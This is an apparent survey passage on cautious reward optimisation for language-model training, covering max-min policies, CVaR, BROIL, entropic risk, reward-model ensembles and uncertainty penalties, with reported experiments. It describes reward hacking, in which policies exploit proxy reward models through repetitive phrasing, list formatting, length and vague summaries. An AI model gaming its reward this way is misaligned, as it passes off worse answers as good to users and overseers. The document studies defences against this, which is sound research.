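The penalty disappears when L = 1 + t·P, meaning that the frequency of each action rises linearly with its proxy score. In a one-step choice with ρ = 0.4, where the lowest proxy score is 1.5 standard deviations below average, t can be as high as 2/3. At t = 2/3, the true reward improves by 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27 standard deviations under every function in the set. The exponential weighting from a KL penalty deviates from this linear relationship, and does so by a large amount under strong optimisation.

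This set is not rectangular, so the adversary cannot make every action as bad as possible at once. However, the correlation does not constrain the reward for behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The adversary can make such behaviour arbitrarily bad, so a max-min policy has to avoid it even if it would be excellent.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which maximises the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². They used simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and tomato watering, plus a language-model task. In the language-model task, a 70-million-parameter model served as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The table gives rewards on the scaled measure. The worst-case rewards exclude behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

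| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training had a better worst case than ORPO in every task, but a lower true reward in three of the five. The reference policy scores exactly 0 under every function in the set, so an exact max-min solution could never have a worst case below 0, yet all the trained policies did. The max-min policies are therefore far more robust than ORPO's in several tasks, but they are not guaranteed to improve on the reference policy.

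The choice of ρ had a large effect. In the tomato task, the reference policy earned 5.96 on the original reward scale. Max-min training earned between 6.7 and 8.2 for values of ρ from 0.2 to 0.6, but only 0.1 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.4 at ρ = 0.9. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.9 to too much trust in the proxy and the failure at 0.1 to too much caution. But a cautious policy would have stayed near the reference policy and earned about 6, so poor optimisation is a more likely cause of the failure at 0.1.

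They picked the value of ρ that gave the best worst case, but a higher ρ usually improves the worst case simply by shrinking the set of plausible reward functions. They also propose estimating ρ from a sample of behaviour with known true rewards and using the lower end of its confidence interval. If 100 independent samples show a correlation of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55.

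Knowing the form of the reward can shrink the set more usefully. In a second version of the method, the adversary can only choose positive weights for a few known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task. Within this smaller set, the policy did guarantee an improvement over the reference policy of 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the features of the true reward, some of which were missing from the proxy, these figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

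## Risk measures between the average and the worst case

In the running example, averaging selects B despite a 20% chance of −8, while worst-case optimisation selects A however small that chance is, as long as R3 counts as plausible. Risk measures lie between these two rules because they give bad outcomes more weight than good ones but still depend on each outcome's probability.

### The average over the worst cases

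The best-known measures come from finance. Value at risk (VaR) is the highest reward that a response falls below with at most a chosen probability q. With q = 25%, B's VaR is 8, because the probability of a reward below 8 is only 20%. It would still be 8 if R3 gave B a reward of −8,000, because VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes below the cut-off are. Brown and colleagues point out that finding the policy with the highest VaR is also NP-hard.

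Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids both problems by averaging over the worst fraction q of the probability. The worst quarter for B consists of the 20% for R3 and 5% from R2, which gives (0.20 × −8 + 0.05 × 8) / 0.25 = −4.8. With −8,000 in place of −8, it would be about −6,400. An equivalent formula is easier to optimise:

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − (1/q) · E[max(σ − X, 0)] },

where X is the reward and the best σ is the VaR. For B, σ = 8 gives 8 − 4 × 0.2 × 16 = −4.8 again.

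Here X is uncertain because the reward function is uncertain. Work on language models often applies CVaR to a different source of uncertainty. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Chaudhary and colleagues that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of sampled responses, all scored by one reward model. This protects against a policy that sometimes answers badly, but not against a reward model that is wrong. If the reward model were R1, a policy that always gave B would earn 10 every time and appear to carry no risk.

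### Weighing the average against the tail

Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, maximises a weighted sum of the average and the CVaR:

λ · E[J(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[J(π, R)].

J(π, R) is again the policy's average reward under R, and λ is now the weight on the mean. The table shows the results for the running example with λ = 0.8 and q = 20%.

| Response | Mean | Worst fifth | 0.8 × mean + 0.2 × worst fifth |
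|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4 | 4.00 |
| B | 5.8 | −8 | 3.04 |
| C | 4.9 | 2 | 4.32 |
| D | 3.3 | 0 | 2.64 |

C has the highest score, and no random mixture of responses does better. A is best when λ is below about 0.69, and B is best when λ is above about 0.92. The choice also depends on the size of the tail. If q is 50%, the CVaR of B rises to 1.6, and B scores 4.96 against 4.68 for C. Unlike in the pure worst case, probabilities matter too. If the probability of R3 fell to 0.1%, the CVaR of B over the worst fifth would be 7.9, and B would have the highest score by a wide margin.

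For tasks with finitely many states and known dynamics, BROIL is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Its variables describe how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return under any sampled reward function is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and linear constraints keep them consistent with the dynamics. The only nonlinear term is max(σ − X, 0). An extra variable for each sampled reward function replaces this term and must be at least σ − X and at least 0. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

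The first experiment concerned a factory machine that ages through four stages. Replacing its parts is expensive. Leaving them alone is cheap on average but has a small chance of causing very costly damage, and that chance grows with age. The experiment used 2,000 reward functions drawn from the prior and measured CVaR over the worst 1%. The policy that maximised average reward never replaced anything. The policy for λ = 0 sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Policies for intermediate values of λ had slightly lower average reward but much better CVaR.

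In the experiment with red and white cells from the previous section, BROIL beat both LPAL and a risk-neutral method on average reward and on CVaR. However, Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the same posterior BROIL had optimised against, so the result shows that the optimisation works, but not that the cautious policy does better under a person's true reward function.

### Larger tasks

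A robot with continuous movements has no finite list of states, so the linear program does not apply. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced it with ordinary reinforcement learning and called the result PG-BROIL. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Score the recording under every sampled reward function.
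3. Find the cut-off σ, and with it the reward functions that make up the policy's worst fraction q.
4. Improve the policy on a weighted average of the reward functions, in which each one's probability is multiplied by λ, or by λ + (1 − λ)/q if it is in the tail.

For a policy that always gives B, with λ = 0.8 and q = 20%, only R3 is in the tail. The weights become 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36, so training works as if R3 had a probability of 36% instead of 20%. The method needs no more runs than ordinary training, because the same recording can be used for every reward function.

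Javed and colleagues first tested whether λ had the intended effect. A simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing grey terrain, where the reward was 5 on average but had a 5% chance of being −500. With a high λ the robot drove straight across, and with a low λ it took a longer route around it. Training became unstable near λ = 0, where the policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both average reward and CVaR.

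They then inferred the posterior from a few comparisons between demonstrations. TrashBot has to pick up litter in a white area and stay off the grey border around it. Reacher is a robot arm that has to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration entered.

| Policy trained on | TrashBot: litter collected | TrashBot: steps on the border | Reacher: steps in the unknown region | Reacher: steps at the target |
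|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average reward function | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, caution made the robot more active. The best-fitting reward function gave a small reward for being in the white area, so its policy mostly stayed there. Some of the sampled reward functions penalised being there, so a policy that had to do well under all of them needed to collect litter. PG-BROIL also scored 23.9 in the Atari game Boxing, while no other method scored above 1.7.

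These scores use the true reward, which makes them stronger evidence than the grid experiment. But for TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues reported the scores for the best λ, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward cannot choose λ by comparing these scores. The Reacher and Boxing results also come from only three training runs each.

### An adversary who pays to distort the belief

CVaR treats reward functions differently depending on which side of a cut-off they fall. The entropic risk measure replaces the cut-off with a smooth reweighting. Hahami and colleagues derive it from a game in which an adversary replaces the system's belief p about a response's reward with another distribution Q, but pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The effective reward is

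r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) }.

The solution uses the same rearrangement as the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Let Q* be proportional to p · exp(−r/β). The expression in braces then equals

−β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)] + β · KL(Q‖Q*).

The first term does not depend on Q, and the second is zero when Q = Q*. Therefore

r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

For response C with β = 2, the adversary shifts the probabilities of R1, R2 and R3 from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. C's average reward under these new probabilities is 3.41, and the penalty for shifting them adds 0.78, for a total of 4.19.

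| Response | Mean | β = 50 | β = 2 | β = 1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| B | 5.8 | 5.28 | −4.78 | −6.39 | −8 |
| C | 4.9 | 4.88 | 4.19 | 3.50 | 2 |
| D | 3.3 | 3.15 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0 |

B is best when β is above about 29, C when it is between about 1.6 and 29, and A when it is below about 1.6. When β is very large, the penalty for distorting the probabilities is so high that the adversary barely changes them, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest reward and r̃ approaches the minimum.

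If the belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance s², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + s²/(2β²)), and the formula reduces to

r̃ = μ − s²/(2β).

The two responses in the linear-head example have almost equal means, but with β = 1 their effective rewards are 1.89 and −2.1. The second response, which has four legal citations, scores much lower because its variance is 8.3, compared with 0.19 for the first.

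### Penalties on the spread

Many systems subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, as Coste and colleagues do with the variance of an ensemble's scores. According to Hahami and colleagues' derivation, this is equivalent to the entropic measure when the belief is a bell curve, with a coefficient of 1/(2β). Other systems subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which is equivalent to CVaR for a bell curve. Averaging over the worst 20% subtracts 1.40 standard deviations from the mean, and averaging over the worst 5% subtracts 2.06. With λ = 0.8 and q = 20%, BROIL's total penalty is therefore (1 − 0.8) × 1.40 = 0.28 standard deviations.

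Doubling every reward doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. Developers who rescale their rewards therefore have to change the coefficient of a variance penalty, but not that of a standard-deviation penalty.

For beliefs that are not bell curves, the variance formula can be badly wrong. B has a variance of 48.4, so at β = 1 the formula gives 5.8 − 24.2 = −18.4, although B is worth at least −8 under every candidate. The formula is the first two terms of a series, and adding the third term, which accounts for skew, increases the error by lowering the score to about −99. Such approximations are reliable only when the spread is small compared with β. At β = 50, the variance formula gives B a score of 5.32, close to the exact 5.28.

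A variance penalty lowers a response's score for unusually high rewards as well as unusually low ones. Suppose a response F is worth 4 under R1 and R2 and 40 under R3. F is at least as good as A under every candidate, yet the variance formula at β = 1 gives it about −92, and subtracting one standard deviation gives −3.2, both below A's 4. CVaR and the exact entropic formula avoid this problem because raising a reward under one candidate can never lower either of them. The entropic formula gives F 4.2, and BROIL with the earlier settings gives it 9.8.

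*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) proposes a variance penalty for language models and acknowledges that the penalty can correct too much or too little when the errors have heavy tails. The paper defines risk as the probability of doing worse than the reference policy under the true reward, which ignores the size of the loss. If the reference policy always gives C, A has an 80% chance of doing worse and B only a 20% chance, even though B can be worse by 10 points and A by no more than 2.

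### Estimates from a few ensemble members

A reward-model ensemble often has only 3 to 10 members, too few to estimate the variance of their scores accurately. If the scores are normally distributed, the typical relative error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)). The error is 71% for five members and 32% for 20, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200. With β = 1 and a true variance of 4, the penalty should be 2, but estimating it from five members would typically give an error of about 1.4.

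One can also put the members' scores straight into the entropic formula:

r̃ ≈ −β · log( (1/K) · Σ exp(−r_k/β) ).

This estimate always lies between the lowest score and the mean. On average it is too high, because a small sample tends to miss the rare bad cases that matter most. In the running example, five random draws from the posterior miss R3 with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. The estimate for B is then at least 8, whatever β is. If R3 does appear and β is small, R3's score almost entirely determines the estimate.

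Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, since features such as skew are even harder to estimate than variance. The formula can give a response a score below every member's. Such a score is too low to be the true reward if the members are the only candidates, as in the running example, but it may be reasonable if they are samples from a continuous posterior, because the true reward can then be lower than all of their scores. The formula therefore suits a Bayesian linear head, whose posterior is a bell curve by construction, better than an ensemble in which most members give a response a high score and one or two give it a very low one.

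### When uncertainty raises the reward

Changing two signs in the entropic formula gives

r̃ = β · log E_p[exp(r/β)],

which is never below the mean. For a bell curve it equals μ + s²/(2β), so the response with four citations would score 6.2 instead of −2.1.

This formula follows from control as inference, an approach that Levine (2018) sets out in detail in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. It treats choosing an action as Bayesian inference. One defines an event O, "this response is optimal", and assumes that its probability is exp(r/β), with the rewards shifted so that none is above zero. One then infers which response the system probably gave if O happened. With the reference policy π₀ as the prior, Bayes' rule gives π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which is exactly the optimal policy under a KL penalty. If the reward is uncertain, the probability of O becomes the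 average of exp(r/β) over the belief about the reward, which leads to the optimistic formula.

The bonus arises because conditioning on O also changes the belief about the reward function. If the system gives B and β = 2, assuming that B was optimal raises the probability of R1 from 50% to 82% and lowers that of R3 from 20% to almost zero, even though the system has no new evidence about the reward function.

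Levine describes the same problem in planning when actions have random results. An agent that conditions on success behaves as if it could influence its luck, and takes very risky actions for a small chance of a high reward. To fix this, Levine holds the probabilities of the results fixed and lets only the policy vary, which restores the ordinary expected value. For reward functions, this means holding the belief at p. The objective is then the posterior mean reward minus the KL penalty, the same objective that averaging maximises. Expected reward gives neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty because it is linear, so equal chances of gaining 3 points and losing 3 points cancel. The exponentials in the other two formulas are curved and give one side more weight. Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic formula Bayesian-optimal under the assumption about O. Without that assumption, the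 usual Bayesian rule is to maximise the mean.

Optimism can still be useful for learning. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) describes an agent with one action that always gives a reward of 1, many that give slightly less, and one that always gives either 2 or −2, though the agent does not know which. Popular methods based on control as inference put the average reward of this uncertain action, 0, into the exponential, so the agent hardly ever tries it, even though trying it would reveal its true reward. K-learning instead averages the exponential over the two possible rewards. With β = 1, this values the uncertain action at 1.33, more than the certain 1, so the agent soon tries it. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) builds on K-learning and uses this bonus for uncertainty to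 direct exploration.

The bonus can also be far too large, because it depends on how uncertain the agent is, not on what it could gain by reducing that uncertainty. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) analyses an agent whose rewards drift over time. Under the exponential assumption, the agent's bonus is the variance divided by 1 − γ, which is ten times the variance when the discount factor γ is 0.9. In every condition tested, this agent did substantially worse than one that never explored, and the gap was largest where drift renewed the uncertainty fastest.

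Optimism is the wrong choice for a policy that is about to serve users, because it favours the responses whose estimated rewards are most uncertain.

### How much caution

The posterior does not determine how cautious a system should be, and Brown and colleagues relate that choice to the stakes. A self-driving car that meets an unknown object should treat it as a hazard, while a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown floor pattern can carry on. They suggest computing policies for a range of λ, so that a designer can see how much average reward they would give up for each improvement in the tail.

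No single value of λ works for every task. Javed and colleagues used 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.3 for Boxing and 0.15 for Reacher. In their experiments, λ had little or no effect when the tail covered 20% or more of the probability, but most applications use a tail of 10% or less.

Hahami and colleagues propose removing a parameter by giving the adversary the same β as the KL penalty. They acknowledge that the two play different roles, since the adversary's β should reflect how far to distrust the posterior. Language-model training often uses a small β for the KL penalty, so tying the two can produce extreme caution. At β = 0.1, a response whose reward has a standard deviation of 1 would lose 5 points, and one with a standard deviation of 2 would lose 20.

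Caution may also partly make up for an inaccurate posterior. Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximise average reward with ones that maximise CVaR over the worst tenth, on the 100 random grids described earlier. Random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior, the most accurate one, to score all the policies.

| Posterior | True reward, average policy | True reward, CVaR policy | Worst tenth, average policy | Worst tenth, CVaR policy |
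|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk's posterior, caution changed little. With QVIRL's slightly less accurate posterior, caution lowered the true reward by about 4 points and hardly improved the tail. It helped greatly with AVRIL, whose posterior is much too narrow. But AVRIL's cautious policy earned only half as much as ValueWalk's, so improving the posterior helped more than adding caution. The truly optimal policy scored −4.1 on the worst tenth because it passes through states that the demonstrations had left uncertain, so a very cautious system would have rejected it.

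### Bounding the possible loss

A designer can also set an acceptable loss and check whether a policy stays within it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with samples from the posterior:

1. Draw N reward functions, scaled so that the absolute values of their feature weights add up to one. Without a fixed scale, the loss could be any size.
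2. For each one, compute the policy's regret.
3. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest.
4. To bound the 95th percentile, take a value slightly further up the list than the sample's own 95th percentile, to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 independent samples and 95% confidence, it is the 961st.

The method works for any policy, including one written by hand. Brown and Niekum suggest that a hospital robot learning to lift patients could keep asking for demonstrations until its bound was low enough.

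They tested the method on 200 random grids where the true reward was known. The bound on the 95th percentile held in 98% of cases. It exceeded the true regret by 0.94 on average after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. An earlier theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire exceeded the true regret by 143 after one demonstration, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to come within 0.94.

In a driving simulation with a single demonstration of safe driving, the method correctly ranked a careful driver first, one that ignored other cars second, and one that tried to hit them last. The corresponding worst-case bound ranked the careful driver last because it considered only the feature whose frequency differed most from the demonstration. The careful driver preferred the right lane, while the demonstrator had used all three lanes.

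The accuracy of these bounds depends on the posterior. When the simulated demonstrators acted at random 20% of the time, the bounds were accurate for rationality coefficients above 1 and up to 10. With a coefficient of 50, under which almost every action counts as deliberate, the bounds were often lower than the true regret.

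## Experiments on over-optimisation in language models

Researchers have tested several of these cautious rules on language models, mostly with the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward. If a rule prevents over-optimisation, the gold reward should not fall, however far the optimisation goes.

### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues ran the first such test of ensembles in 2023, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. The policy wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. They trained five proxies, each with 44 million parameters, on the same comparisons. The proxies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They ran the experiment both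 with the gold model's original choices and with a quarter of them flipped.

Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. For best-of-n, the policy generated up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Selecting the best of 12,500 gives a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the reference policy.

With the minimum or the variance penalty, the gold reward never declined, whether or not the labels were noisy. The mean also prevented over-optimisation with clean labels, but not with noisy ones. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so they are hard to compare with gains in other studies.

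Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty slowed the decline in gold reward but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped the decline without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy, stopping the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold reward was much lower.

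The members' disagreement during PPO suggests why the penalty helped. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised only the mean, but by about 20% when the objective also penalised variance. A policy that ignores disagreement therefore drifts towards responses that some members overrate.

The ensembles still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth member helped little. Coste and colleagues chose the KL coefficients for their main PPO comparison based on the final gold reward, which a developer could not observe. They chose the weight of the variance penalty for best-of-n similarly, but most reasonable weights worked about equally well.

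*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses fewer computing resources than separate reward models by putting three linear heads on one language model and taking the lowest of their scores. The shared model is trained along with the heads, not frozen. In PPO experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, policies trained against the three heads reached about as much gold reward as those trained against three full reward models, while policies trained against a single reward model over-optimised it. Training the shared model may matter, since Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ensembles of last layers brought only limited improvement. Three members may also be too few for a full ensemble to show its advantage.

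### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion in the same year. They used human labels for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For the third task, writing summaries that are factually consistent with their source, the reward models were trained on labels for single texts. For each task, they compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining to ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning.

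Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained differently. On Reddit summaries, with reward models of 3 billion parameters, the best-of-n response chosen by these ensembles beat the starting policy's response 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single model. A larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons judged the responses. PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, also rated the ensembles above single models.

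How the scores were combined made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did worse than the other rules overall. This seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' results, in which the mean failed on noisy data. But Eisenstein and colleagues sampled at most 64 responses, a KL divergence of 3.2 nats, so the policy had much less opportunity to exploit errors.

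Reinforcement learning took the policies much further from the reference policy, and over-optimisation reappeared. According to the first judge, it was most common with single reward models but also affected many ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, it occurred only with the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters. PaLM 2 detected more over-optimisation than the first judge, which was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies and evidently shared some of their mistakes.

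Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for response patterns that every ensemble member rewarded. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Three of the five members had the same effect when used alone.

For Reddit summaries, people slightly preferred longer texts and texts that copied more from the post. Training amplified these preferences, doubling both the length of the summaries and the amount of copied text. Training for factual accuracy shortened the summaries and removed their numbers, since a short, vague summary contains fewer statements that could be wrong. Ensembles helped little on this task, probably because every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy.

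An ensemble cannot detect errors that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close comparisons but can underestimate it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same way. They expect the same weakness in Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks, and recommend methods that measure how far a response lies from the training data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors on the responses that optimisation produces.

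### The limit of a growing ensemble

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out when more members help. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where r is the learned reward. Since w averages to 1 over the reference policy's responses, the gain in true reward R* is

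E_π[R*] − E_π₀[R*] = Cov(R*, w),

with the covariance taken over those same responses. The gain shrinks, and can become negative, when the largest weights fall on overrated responses.

Suppose the n members of an ensemble come from independent runs of the same training procedure, and let r̄ be the average reward function over infinitely many runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward earned by optimising the ensemble mean approaches the true reward earned by optimising r̄, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, this limit is the best that any policy can do under the penalty. But if all runs tend to overrate lists, r̄ overrates them too, and a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to optimising that wrong reward function.

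Averaging achieves little when ensemble members share most of their error. Suppose each member's error on a response has a shared part with a standard deviation of 2 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 1. A single member is typically wrong by √(4 + 1) = 2.24, the mean of five by √(4 + 1/5) = 2.05, and the mean of infinitely many by 2. The members' scores differ from one another by only about 1, so their disagreement also understates the error by about half. Using different pretraining runs makes more of the error individual, so averaging can remove more of it.

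The theorem covers only the mean, and its guarantee weakens quickly as the KL penalty weight β decreases. The bound contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute reward. For M = 1, this is about 7 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles, but their result matches the pattern Eisenstein and colleagues found.

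### Penalties for unfamiliar responses

The members of an ensemble may all be wrong together, so a penalty could instead come from a single reward model. In nearly the same best-of-n experiment that Coste and colleagues ran, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Laplace-LoRA. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a proxy built on a 70-million-parameter model, and up to 12,500 responses per prompt.

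The paper gives an example of over-optimisation. When a user asked for a company that gives back to the community, a policy trained too long against a proxy repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored this response 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

In the best-of-n experiment, the gold reward of the responses chosen by the ordinary proxy fell at large n, and subtracting the Laplace-LoRA uncertainty from the proxy reward considerably reduced this fall. Penalties based on the variance and on the standard deviation worked about equally well. An ensemble without Laplace-LoRA also did much better than a single proxy, and adding Laplace-LoRA to each member improved it further. Yang and colleagues present these results as curves and do not state the size of the gains. Their conclusion also mentions a benefit in reinforcement learning, but they report only best-of-n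 experiments.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity more directly. Their method, called caution, has three steps:

1. Collect ordinary responses from the policy and record the reward model's internal features for each one.
2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce those features.
3. When choosing among n new responses, subtract a multiple of the predictor's squared error from each reward.

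The predictor should have low error on responses like those it was trained on and high error on unfamiliar ones. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning use the same kind of error as a bonus for visiting new situations, whereas a cautious method uses it as a penalty.

Yu and colleagues tested caution on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with up to n = 512 responses per question. They counted correct answers, so they needed no gold model. The predictor learned only from responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. Each cell of the table gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any n, followed by the percentage at n = 512.

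| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests. On the two harder ones, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best, because the reward model made results worse and the penalty only partly offset this.

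Formatting may explain some of the gain. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and raised a short, correct and properly formatted one from 976th to first. If the marking depends on the format, choosing typical responses improves the score even when the reasoning is no better.

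The predictor also has to be fairly weak. Full-size predictors reproduced the features with about half the error of small ones but led to worse answers, because they could also reproduce unfamiliar features. Accuracy at n = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9% when a random network's features replaced the reward model's, with the same penalty weight. The weight needed little tuning on GSM8K, where 0.6 and 0.8 worked almost equally well.

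A worst-case argument leads to a similar penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) bounds the error of a linear reward head much as the ellipsoid of plausible weights does, but replaces the curvature matrix H with Σ, the covariance matrix of the features of the starting policy's responses. The penalty for a response is

√B · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h),

where h is the response's features, measured from their average over the starting policy's responses, and B is an assumed limit on the variance of the reward model's errors over those responses. The paper uses this derivation to justify a penalty that it had introduced on empirical grounds.

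H grows as people make more comparisons, but Σ, which replaces it in the penalty, depends only on the policy's responses. A new kind of answer would therefore keep a high penalty even after thousands of people had compared answers of that kind, unless the developer lowered B. Yu and colleagues' predictor has the same limitation. Both methods can detect errors on strange responses that an ensemble may miss because its members share them, but they also penalise excellent responses that are unusual.

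### Reward models trained to be cautious

Reward models can also be trained to be cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes an ordinary proxy to give pessimistic scores, then optimises a policy on those scores with PPO. Optimising the original proxy without a KL penalty led to reward hacking. With the pessimistic version, the policy had a higher win rate without the KL penalty than with it. This result is stronger than that of Coste and colleagues, whose cautious ensembles still needed a small KL penalty, but it comes from a single method and should be checked in other settings. The method is appealing in practice because it lets the policy move far from the reference policy when the pessimistic reward supports the change.

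Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to prevent the reward model from learning misleading features in the first place. Their model, BNRM, calculates a reward as

r(y) = θ(y) · Φ,

where θ(y) records how strongly each of many factors is present in a response and Φ records how much each factor counts. All the entries are non-negative, and the priors favour values near zero, so only a few factors matter. Variational inference fits a distribution to both quantities. Duan and colleagues interpret the spread in θ as aleatoric uncertainty and the spread in Φ as epistemic uncertainty.

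BNRM relies on its priors, rather than a penalty on uncertain responses, to remove factors, such as length, that happened to accompany people's choices. But the priors have little influence in practice, because Duan and colleagues multiply the prior terms in the training objective by 0.00001. Bayes' rule would give the prior on each response's factors a weight of 1, so the fitted distributions may be far from a true posterior.

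The resulting reward models were more accurate than ordinary ones. After training on 40,000 comparisons, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% on RewardBench with BNRM, 64.5% with ordinary training and 65.2% as part of an ensemble. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the features instead, reached 71.2%. BNRM also reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.49 to 0.12 on pairs where the worse response was longer and better formatted. It improved a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model only slightly, from 93.1% to 93.6%.

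Results for trained policies are less clear. Duan and colleagues used BNRM and PPO to train two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the same models before this training, but averaging the individual scores in the same table gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Two benchmarks, for trivia and reading comprehension, account for nearly all of the first gain, and scores on the other six rose by 0.6 points on average. For the second model, four of the five other methods had slightly higher averages than BNRM.

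Judges preferred the first model's responses after training. GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's response in 50% of cases and the untrained model's in 22%, and called the other 28% ties. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs. One preferred the trained model by 52% to 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the other preferred it by 50% to 20%.

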